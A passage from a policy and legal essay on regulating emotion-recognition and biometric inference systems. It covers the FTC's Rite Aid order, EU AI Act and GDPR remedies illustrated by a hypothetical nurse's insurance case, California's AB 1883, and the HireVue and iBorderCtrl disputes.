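A regulator can make a withdrawal binding. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, did so with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, in a case about identification rather than inference. According to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*, the chain used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it had previously linked to shoplifting or other trouble.

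In *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the FTC alleged that the company's system falsely tagged shoppers as thieves, particularly women and people of colour. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* summarises the complaint, in which the FTC alleged that Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy, enforced standards for image quality, trained its staff properly or considered whether mistakes would harm some groups more than others. A competent impact assessment would have raised all of these points before Rite Aid installed any cameras. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, so no court ruled on them.

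The settlement bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Inside Privacy quotes wording that also covers facial "analysis", so the chain probably couldn't switch to cameras that supposedly read shoppers' intentions. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies to do the same. EPIC, the campaign group that had complained about HireVue, adds in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* that the order requires independent assessments.

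The FTC had ordered companies to delete models before. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company it had accused of misleading users about face recognition, required the company to delete the models it had developed with users' photographs. In 2022 the FTC made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete algorithms built with data from children whose parents hadn't consented.

A company ordered to delete only the data could still profit from them. If the wristband's maker trained its model on readings it had no right to use, it could erase every reading and still sell the score. An order to delete the model as well would prevent this, but only if someone can trace which data went into each version and whether the maker has licensed a copy to another firm. Such an order is much easier to enforce if an auditor has recorded where the training data came from.

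### What EU authorities can order

The AI Act gives each country's market surveillance authorities similar powers over AI products. They can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and can inspect its source code if other ways of checking have failed. For an insurer, the authority will normally be the financial supervisor.

If the authority finds that a system poses a risk and breaks the Act's rules, it can require the company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it, within 15 working days at most. Withdrawing the wristband would stop new sales, but a recall would also cover the 40,000 bands customers already have. If the company doesn't act, the authority can restrict or prohibit the product. It can also demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the system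 has a certificate and the harm appears only in use.

The Act sets maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaching most of the duties on high-risk systems. For large companies the higher figure applies, so an insurer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million for a prohibited practice and €60 million for a high-risk breach. For small companies the lower figure applies, so a wristband maker with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000 for a high-risk breach, and the threat of a recall would probably deter it more.

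The Act doesn't specifically provide for deleting a model because of how the company obtained its training data. But the EDPB accepted in a December 2024 opinion that data protection authorities may order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully, if milder measures aren't enough.

### The case for a ban

An order against one company leaves its competitors free to sell the same inference, so some critics want to ban emotion recognition altogether. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority asked for views on how to interpret the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. EPIC (2024) replied that the technology should be banned in all contexts. The AI Now Institute likewise wants "bright-line" rules, which forbid a practice without weighing each case.

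EPIC and Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, both doubt that emotion recognition works. EPIC thinks that identifying emotions from outward signs is "likely impossible", since people hide their feelings and express them differently across cultures. The ICO was more cautious, warning in October 2022 that systems that analyse signals such as heartbeats and skin moisture might not work "yet, or indeed ever". It said it hadn't seen any emotion AI that satisfied data protection requirements, but it told organisations to assess the risks before using these systems and didn't call for a ban. The evidence fits the ICO's position better, because tests give good reason to distrust current products but can't show that nobody will ever build a better one.

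EPIC also argues that emotion recognition harms privacy and autonomy whether or not it works. This is a stronger reason for a ban because improving the technology wouldn't remove the harm. An accurate mood score would show a manager what an employee had chosen to keep to herself. But the argument is weak when someone privately reads her own score, so it supports banning certain uses rather than the technology itself.

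People's ability to refuse consent also depends on the setting. EPIC points out that students can rarely refuse monitoring or change schools to avoid it, and employees are in much the same position. By contrast, someone playing a video game that responds to their mood can turn the feature off.

Some opponents also object to audits, because an auditor who reports that a system reads men's and women's emotions equally well implies that a sufficiently accurate system would be acceptable. *Gender Shades* gives this objection some support, because the companies responded with better gender classifiers, and Microsoft took four more years to decide it shouldn't offer one. The AI Now Institute adds that companies escape scrutiny by describing biometric systems as "safety features" or productivity tools.

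Yet the opponents' best evidence comes from testing. EPIC, for example, cites the review of facial expressions by Barrett and colleagues. An audit legitimises a bad practice mainly when the auditor may only suggest improvements, so her contract should let her conclude that nobody should use the system. Even under a ban, someone still has to decide what counts as an emotion, a workplace or an exception, as the Dutch authority's questions show.

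### Medical, safety and workplace uses

The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2022 that a blanket ban would block useful applications, and that rules matched to each system's risk could separate them from harmful ones. It proposed minimum scientific standards, audits by outside firms and a right to opt out in most cases. It also accepted bans on the worst uses, such as inferring sexual orientation, so the dispute is mostly about which uses should be banned.

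One of the institute's medical examples is software that looks for signs of pain in babies and sedated patients, who can't describe their pain. A nurse can't watch them constantly, but she can use the software's results to help them, and can examine a patient before acting. Testing is difficult because developers can't ask a sedated patient whether the software is right and have to rely on other signs of pain. Still, the software is valuable, and a ban on all inferences from the body would prohibit it. A ban on emotion recognition need not, since EU guidance treats pain as a physical state, not an emotion. The institute is doubtful about software that diagnoses mental illness from a face.

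On safety, the institute cites the EU's requirement that new vehicles detect drowsy and distracted drivers. It says the measure should save more than 25,000 lives by 2038, but that forecast covers a package of vehicle rules, including automatic braking. The case for drowsiness detection is still good, because it is easy to check whether a driver's eyes are closed and the driver benefits from the warning. The AI Now Institute worries about what happens if insurers or the police get the data. A rule could allow the alarm but forbid sharing the data.

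But companies also use the word "safety" for much weaker inferences. EPIC describes an aggression detector, sold to American schools, that the news organisation ProPublica tested in 2019. Its developers had trained it in a Dutch pub district, and cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off. A false alarm could send a guard to confront a pupil who had only coughed.

The institute's proposals look weakest in the workplace. An opt-out does little to protect an employee if her manager can see that she used it, and an audit can't change who sets her pay. Employers would lose little from a ban on tracking employees' emotions, since they can ask staff how they are or measure their workload directly.

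These cases support a ban where people can't realistically refuse and the result goes to someone with power over them. Elsewhere, the maker should have to prove that the inference works before anyone relies on it. The EU's treatment of life insurance looks lenient by the test for a ban. A customer who needs cover to get a mortgage may find it almost as hard to refuse the wristband as an employee would, but the AI Act classes the insurer's scheme as high-risk rather than banning it.

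### California's ban at work

California's Assembly Bill 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bans employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to infer their emotional states or to collect neural data. Californian laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to HR Dive.

ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data, but the statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), also covers tools that collect employees' communications and behaviour, so an employer couldn't use AI to search emails for anger. The EU's ban doesn't extend that far. However, the Californian law doesn't mention intentions, so software that predicts who will resign seems to remain legal unless it works by inferring emotions.

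Some products will be hard to classify. HR Dive describes Burger King's "Patty", an assistant in employees' headsets that recognises phrases associated with friendliness. Patty probably infers no emotion if it only counts these phrases, but it does infer emotion if it reports that a cashier seems unhappy.

The safety clause is unclear. Under it, the ban doesn't prohibit employers from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise" if the tool does none of the forbidden things. A haulier could read this as permission to monitor drivers' anger for safety reasons. A driver could reply that even a safety tool must not do the forbidden things. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that an earlier version allowed safety tools only if they made no AI inferences from emotional, gait or neural data. The haulier can argue that lawmakers removed this limit on purpose.

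A separate exemption covers the development of aircraft and of products for defence, national security and space, but only where a federal law or contract makes the surveillance reasonably necessary.

An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations. If an employer tracks the moods of 200 workers, the maximum could be $500 if the whole scheme counts as one violation, or $100,000 if each worker counts as one. Courts can also award punitive damages and order the employer to stop.

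The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the ban. Lawmakers removed employees' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. One clause still says an employee may recover a penalty, but the provisions on lawsuits mention only the commissioner and prosecutors.

The law leaves much to other checks. It protects employees but not customers, students or policyholders, and apparently not job applicants in video interviews. It restricts employers but not the companies that sell them the software. Employers may still infer health, age or character from the body if no other law stops them, although the earlier version would have barred them from inferring traits protected by discrimination law, such as disability. Senate Bill 947, signed the same day, limits what an employer can do with some of these inferences. Xinhua's *California governor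 signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that if a decision to discipline or dismiss a worker relies mainly on an automated system, a person must corroborate it.

AB 1883 doesn't require employers to register, assess or audit their surveillance tools. The commissioner can investigate, but will probably depend largely on complaints, as New York City did with its law on hiring software. Employees can't complain about a mood score they don't know their employer has.

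## Reaching the people whose bodies are measured

A regulator can punish a company without helping any of its customers. The fine on Budapest Bank, for example, did not compensate the callers whose voices the bank had analysed. A customer who wants a remedy usually has to pursue it herself, using rights spread across data protection law and the AI Act.

In December 2026, one of the night-shift nurses whose scores the wristband's model inflates gets a letter from her insurer saying it won't renew her life insurance. The insurer doesn't explain in the letter that her average score for the year was 83, that the limit is 80, or that five of her points came from the model's adjustment for night hours. A colleague with the same pulse who worked days would have scored 78 and kept her cover.

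| What she needs to do | Rights that help | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that the band estimates her mood | Notice (AI Act, Article 50; GDPR, Articles 13 and 14) | Yes |
| See the score | Access (GDPR, Article 15) | Yes |
| Understand its role in the decision | Explanation (GDPR, Article 15; AI Act, Article 86) | GDPR yes; Article 86 doubtful |
| Dispute it | Correction, a pause in use, human review (GDPR, Articles 16, 18 and 22) | Yes |
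| Complain | GDPR, Article 77; AI Act, Article 85 | Yes |
| Get a remedy | Court order and compensation (GDPR, Articles 79 and 82) | Yes |

### Learning about the score and seeing it

Article 50 requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system in a professional role to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. Under the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the notice must be clear and accessible and reach them by the time they are first exposed. A card in the box saying "this band estimates your mood" would probably be enough. Article 50 doesn't require the insurer to tell the nurse her score or warn her that a high one can end her cover.

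The GDPR fills part of this gap. The insurer must tell her why it uses her data and who receives it. If it makes significant decisions about her without human involvement, it must also explain the logic behind them and their likely consequences.

Article 50 covers only a few kinds of system. If the maker successfully relabels its stress score as an "arousal index", the notice duty may no longer apply. From December 2027, Article 26 will close much of this loophole by requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. The nurse's husband, who shares her policy but doesn't wear the band, gets no notice under Article 50 because the system never measures him.

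The nurse can see her score by sending the insurer an access request under the GDPR. This is normally free, and the insurer has a month to answer, or up to three in complex cases. But the insurer holds only one number for the whole year, so she should also send a request to the maker for the recordings and the individual scores. A separate right, data portability, lets her get her pulse readings in a format that another program can open. EU data protection regulators interpret that right as covering raw readings from a wearable but not conclusions that a company draws from them. She could therefore give an expert her pulse readings in a usable file, but she might get her stress scores only as a printout.

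### Understanding the score's part in the decision

The nurse can't tell from the number 83 why she lost her cover. In two cases about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice has strengthened her right to an explanation.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused a loan after a German credit agency had scored the applicant. The agency argued that it had made no decision because the bank had the final say. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. An insurer therefore can't avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having an employee sign letters that simply follow the score.

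The second, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complex formula was not enough, because she couldn't understand it. The court suggested that a company could show how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the nurse, the most useful sentence would be "If you had worked days, your average would have been 78." If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

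These rulings help less if an employee really weighs the score against other evidence, because the GDPR's explanation duty applies to automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act applies even if a person makes the final choice. It covers any decision with serious effects that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 doesn't oblige the deployer to change the decision, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation.

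It is unclear whether the nurse can use Article 86 yet. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027. The insurer can argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then. The nurse can reply that lawmakers postponed those rules in 2026 but left Article 86 unchanged. The insurer's argument seems stronger, since Annex III has no effect without the postponed rules. Even after December 2027, the exemption for older systems may exclude her band from Article 86 until the maker significantly changes the band's design.

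### Why an inner state is hard to correct

Article 16 of the GDPR gives the nurse the right to have inaccurate data corrected, but she has no outside record of how stressed she was last year.

Some errors in the score are still easy to prove. If the insurer confused the nurse's band with someone else's, the score is wrong and the insurer must replace it. But if the software calculated 83 as designed, the insurer can say that its record is accurate because it shows what the model produced. The nurse is disputing the method. She says the model measures the wrong thing, but she has neither the model nor the data from other customers that would reveal the fault.

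She may do better to argue about something she can document. Her rota shows when she worked, and an audit that found the night adjustment would show how it changed her score. Together they would make a much stronger case than her memory of feeling calm.

If she contests the accuracy of the score, Article 18 of the GDPR lets her demand that the insurer restrict its use of the data while it checks. If the decision was automated, she can ask for a person to review it. She can also add a statement to incomplete data, for instance that she works nights. Withdrawing her consent would stop future measurement but wouldn't restore her policy.

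### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a different approach in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that EU law gives people considerable control over the data they provide, but much less over the conclusions companies draw from that data. Two rulings by the Court of Justice were central to their argument.

In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis in their files. The court held that the facts about them were personal data but the analysis was not. The court did not see data protection law as a way to check whether officials had reasoned correctly.

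In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland wanted to see his failed exam paper. This time the court took a broader view and held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, since opinions about a person can relate to that person. But he couldn't use the right to correction to improve his answers, because the accuracy of data depends on their purpose, and an exam paper is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day.

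By analogy with *Nowak*, the nurse's stress score is personal data that she can see. Neither ruling gives her a clear right to make the insurer defend its reasoning. Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted to add one for "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation and are hard to verify, and that feed into important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to justify three things:

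- why these data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision;
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. The insurer would have to explain why it may use the nurse's sweat at all, why stress should affect her life insurance, and how it knows that the band measures stress at night. It would struggle to explain how it knows the band works at night if the maker had recorded its volunteers only in the daytime.

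In theory, regulators may be able to demand all this without a new right, because the GDPR already requires companies to process data fairly and keep them accurate. But a person who can't prove what she felt gains a lot from a rule that makes the company prove its method first. The word "acceptable" is also vague. Insurers have always drawn conclusions about their customers, for example from smoking, and a court would have to decide why some conclusions are reasonable and others aren't. Wachter and Mittelstadt accepted that the new right would have to be balanced against companies' interest in forming opinions and keeping their methods secret.

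An inference can be accurate and relevant but still unfair. The proposed right to a reasonable inference can address this only through the word "acceptable", its vaguest term. It remains a proposal, and later rulings strengthen the right to an explanation but do not create a general right to a reasonable inference.

### Complaining and getting a remedy

The nurse can complain to two kinds of authority. One is the market surveillance authority, in this case the financial supervisor. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to it. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the nurse to a decision on her own case. She also has fewer breaches to complain about in December 2026, because the high-risk requirements don't apply yet.

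If she complains to the data protection authority, it must investigate to an appropriate extent and tell her the outcome, and she can go to court if she hears nothing for three months. The authority can order the insurer to answer her access request, correct the score or stop using it. She has to go to court for compensation. The Court of Justice ruled in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach of the GDPR isn't enough by itself, so she would have to prove damage, however minor, such as the extra cost of a replacement policy.

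If she loses a few hundred euros, a lawyer could easily cost more. An EU directive on collective actions therefore lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people for breaches of the GDPR or the AI Act. The 60 night workers would be a natural group, but they don't know about each other, so someone would have to identify them from the insurer's records or an auditor's report.

The EU's new product liability rules won't much help someone who loses an insurance policy. They cover software in products sold after 9 December 2026, but they compensate people only for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data.

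### D.K. against Intuit and HireVue

A complaint in Colorado shows how these steps can go for one person. D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman, had worked at the financial software company Intuit for five tax seasons when she applied for promotion to seasonal manager in 2024. The account below comes from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), so it gives her side.

D.K. knew about the problem before it affected her application. In her first year, Intuit's software had wrongly marked her down for departing from a script because it misinterpreted her accent. Her supervisors said they couldn't fix the measurement and moved her from phone calls to written chats. In 2023 she warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's video interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The team promised to look into it, but she never heard that it had taken any action.

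A year later Intuit invited her to one of these interviews. She asked for captions written by a person. Intuit replied that HireVue's software had subtitles, but when she started the interview she couldn't find a way to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's less accurate automatic captions. The whole assessment took about three hours. She received an automated rejection in August and an email in September advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening". The ACLU of Oklahoma published her reaction, in which she called the comment "deeply offensive".

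In October she asked for her personnel file, which Colorado law entitled her to see. Intuit had sent only a few documents by the time the ACLU drew up the complaint. Public Justice (2025), one of the groups representing her, announced on 19 March 2025 that the groups had filed the complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).

The complaint doesn't establish what the software did with D.K.'s interview. It describes how HireVue's products can turn speech into text and score the text, and cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. Because of the feedback's generic wording and return address, D.K. believed that an automated analysis had produced it. An EU applicant could have asked for the transcript and any score, which would have largely settled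 the question.

HireVue has denied the allegations, according to New England Biz Law Update (2025). Neither agency is publicly known to have ruled on them. The EEOC must keep such complaints confidential, so the case could have ended without a public announcement.

D.K. had an employer to question and lawyers to help her. Many applicants don't, so organisations have a reason to challenge a product more generally. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Emotify, a hiring test in which applicants match faces to emotions. The test doesn't read applicants' own bodies, but the ACLU says it closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. An investigation could help applicants who never found out why they failed.

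### The right to sue in Illinois

Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue directly. Someone whose face or fingerprint a company collected without proper consent can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual losses if they are higher. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a case about a 14-year-old whose thumbprint an amusement park had taken, the state's supreme court ruled that people can sue without proving any further harm. Plaintiffs in Illinois therefore avoid the difficulty the nurse would face in proving damage under the GDPR.

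Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law about face recognition in users' photos. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that every scan counts as a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints. Lawmakers responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one payment for repeated scans of the same kind. The risk of such payments gives companies a much stronger reason to ask for consent than they have under New York City's hiring law, which the city did little to enforce, though critics see the sums as a windfall for lawyers.

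The Illinois law can apply to systems that draw inferences about people as well as those that identify them. In 2024 a federal judge allowed job applicants to continue a lawsuit over HireVue's former facial analysis. However, the applicants can challenge only the collection of their facial data. If a company gets signed consent first, it can draw a completely unfounded conclusion about an applicant's enthusiasm without breaking this law.

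The nurse couldn't use the law even if she lived in Chicago, because it doesn't cover pulse or sweat and exempts many financial institutions, probably including her insurer. Washington State's health data law covers more of the wristband's data and also lets consumers sue, but they must show an injury to their business or property.

### Who can read assessments and audits

The nurse's best evidence may be in an impact assessment or audit report that neither the insurer nor the maker has to publish.

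Metcalf and colleagues argue that accountability means little unless the people affected have a formal way to demand changes, and that they need documents to use it. They give the example of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match. Williams could sue because the arrest had harmed him personally, but he had no legal way to demand that anyone stop using the biased training data behind such systems, which affect everyone in his position. Under a 2024 settlement of his case, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result. But this change came only after his arrest, and a published assessment might have let residents object sooner.

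Laws that require registration or publication differ in what outsiders can see:

| Duty | What the public can see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU database: provider of a high-risk system | The product, its maker and its purpose | Test results for each group |
| EU database: public authority that uses one | The use, with summaries of its impact assessments | Private deployers, such as the insurer |
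| EU database: police, border and asylum uses | Nothing, because the entries are in a restricted section | Everything |
| New York City: hiring software | A summary of the bias audit | Employers that decide the law doesn't cover them |
| Canada: federal government | The completed impact assessment | Private companies |

The nurse could therefore learn from the EU database that the wristband exists, but not that her insurer uses it to refuse renewals. Registering high-risk systems in the database will become compulsory in practice only when the high-risk rules start.

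Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documents on a high-risk system if they need them for their work. Since the 2026 amendment, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the company if necessary. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether someone's rights were violated, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. The nurse can't demand a test herself, but she can take her rota and score to an equality body, which can ask for one. The body must keep trade secrets confidential, so she might learn the result without seeing the evidence.

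### iBorderCtrl

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, tried to get such documents about iBorderCtrl, a research project on a lie detector for border crossings. The EU paid about €4.5 million for the project between 2016 and 2019, with trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered questions from a computer-generated border guard while software analysed small movements of their faces for signs of lying. In an early test with 32 volunteers, the software gave the right answer about three quarters of the time. At that accuracy, almost everyone it flagged at a real border would be honest, since few travellers lie.

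A reporter for the American news site *The Intercept* tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019. She answered 16 questions truthfully, but the software classed four of her answers as false. Travellers didn't normally see their results, and she got hers only by making an access request under European privacy law. She could then see a false result that the guards had no way of noticing, but she couldn't tell how often the software misjudged other people.

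That required the project's own papers. In 2018 Breyer asked the EU's Research Executive Agency for them, including the ethical and legal assessments. The agency withheld much of the material to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved, and he sued. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour. The agency had to reconsider withholding parts of the documents that weren't specific to the technology, such as general discussion of ethics and law, but could still withhold details of the tools and methods. The court accepted that the public had an interest in debating such technology, but thought the research results the project had to publish would be enough to serve that interest. Breyer appealed and lost in September 2023.

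The court's reasoning seems weak for this kind of system. Researchers choose what to publish, and they mostly publish it after the trials, when travellers have already sat in front of the camera. Companies do need some protection, since few would join a research project if competitors could copy their methods. But a report on whether a lie detector is ethical could leave out the source code and still be useful.

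Under the AI Act, polygraphs and similar tools used at borders will count as high-risk. Only the Commission and certain national authorities will have access to their entries in the EU database, so someone in Breyer's position would know less about a lie detector in actual use than he did about a research project.

### Asking the people affected

Breyer's case began after the EU had chosen the project. Affected people can have more influence if someone asks them earlier. Under the GDPR, a controller must seek their views on planned processing "where appropriate", so a reluctant insurer could argue that asking them isn't appropriate. The AI Act's preamble suggests that deployers could involve affected groups in a fundamental rights assessment, but Article 27 doesn't require it. Mantelero gives participation its own section in the 2026 guidance on these assessments, but the guidance doesn't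 create a legal duty either.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute brought together 50 members of the public in 2020 as the Citizens' Biometrics Council to consider biometrics in general. They heard from experts, discussed technologies such as face and voice recognition, and called for stronger law, an independent oversight body and minimum standards. In August 2023 the ICO, the institute and the engagement firm Hopkins Van Mil asked council members what they thought of the regulator's proposed approach to biometrics.

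The ICO published guidance on biometric recognition in February 2024, but it is unclear how much the members influenced it. Their larger demands had little effect on legislation. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* was still calling for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator.

People can also test a system themselves. In *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people across the United States to try emotion recognition in their daily lives for about a week. Several times that week, participants photographed themselves with their phones and wrote down how they felt, and only then saw the emotions Morphcast's software inferred from their faces. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each of them for about an hour.

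Several participants noticed recurring mistakes. The software labeled one man neutral whatever he felt, and two women sad when they weren't. Others suspected that dim light or glasses affected the results, as earlier research had also found. One woman wondered whether eyeliner might make a person seem more awake, because it makes the eyes look bigger. An auditor might never think of testing for that, though it would be easy to do.

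The participants also explained why some errors matter more than others. A table of error rates doesn't show this, because it counts mistaking calm for suspicion the same as mistaking calm for happiness. One man took the label "disgust" as an insult, as if the software were calling him disgusting, and linked it to racial bias in AI. Another, whom the software labelled "suspicious", had got into trouble at school because a teacher thought he looked guilty. The thought of the police receiving such a label frightened him.

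One of the women the software labelled sad decided that it wasn't really wrong, because her face must look that way. Another began to doubt herself. Some people who get a false reading will accept it, which could weaken any system that relies on complaints.

The sample was small and young, with nobody over 39, so the study can't show how often Morphcast's software fails. The researchers treated participants' own reports as the truth about their feelings, partly out of respect for them, though they acknowledge that such reports are flawed. The study also didn't aim to change the product. Howell and colleagues recommended removing or renaming labels such as "disgust", or requiring higher confidence before showing them, but Morphcast had no obligation to follow these recommendations.

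The main objection to participation is that it can make a scheme look more legitimate than it is. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American planner Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as "tokenism" if people can speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. For example, an insurer could invite 20 policyholders to a workshop, ignore their advice and still describe its wristband as "developed with customers".

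The participants' findings are just as useful despite this objection. If one of the 20 policyholders works nights, she might expose a fault that the maker's engineers missed, whatever the insurer's motives. But the objection does show that consultation needs to affect what the insurer does. At the least, the insurer should publish what people told it and explain why it rejected each suggestion it didn't adopt.

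German labour law goes much further, requiring employers to get the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. If a haulier wanted cameras that detect tiredness, its drivers' representatives could insist that the alarm sound only in the cab and that managers never see the data. Policyholders have no such body, but an insurance supervisor could give a panel of them the right to demand an independent test before a scheme starts.

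### People the rights miss

Most of these rights are useful only to people who know they were measured and can prove that the measurement concerned them. Bystanders often can't do either. If a concert camera analyses a man's face without identifying him, the organiser can refuse his access request because it doesn't know which record is his. He could send a photograph to help find it, but he would give up his anonymity to learn what was inferred about him. A sign at the entrance telling him about the camera would help him more than a right to see his data.

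Workers have stronger formal protection. From December 2027, employers in the EU will have to inform them and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. But an employee who complains still has to work under the same manager. A union or works council can complain without singling out one person.

**Children** depend on adults to act for them. *Rosenbach* reached court because the boy's mother sued. The GDPR's preamble says that significant decisions based only on automated processing shouldn't concern a child, but a family insurance policy could still put a band on a teenager and use her scores to price her parents' cover. Regulators rarely hear from teenagers. The ICO did commission a focus group on biometrics in 2023, but with only 12 people aged 15 to 17.

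The GDPR can protect **people abroad** whom the AI Act does not cover. It applies to a company established in the EU even if the people it measures live elsewhere, so a volunteer in Kenya whose pulse data helped train a French company's model could ask that company for her data. The AI Act covers affected people only if they are located in the EU. If the same company sold the finished band to an insurer in Nairobi, a customer who lost her cover would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

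Even people who live under a single legal system can suffer harms that none of its regulators addresses. The Joint Committee on Human Rights based its September 2026 report on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. It found that people in Britain often don't know that AI is used in ways that affect them, and that the law is patchy. Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but none coordinates the work, so some people will be harmed and get no redress. The committee's examples included systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

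The committee also criticised large technology companies' freedom to pass liability on to their customers, who often know less about the system and have fewer resources. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. In the nurse's case, the maker would be responsible for the night adjustment and the insurer for the cut-off at 80. She shouldn't have to work out which of them is to blame before either will answer her letter.
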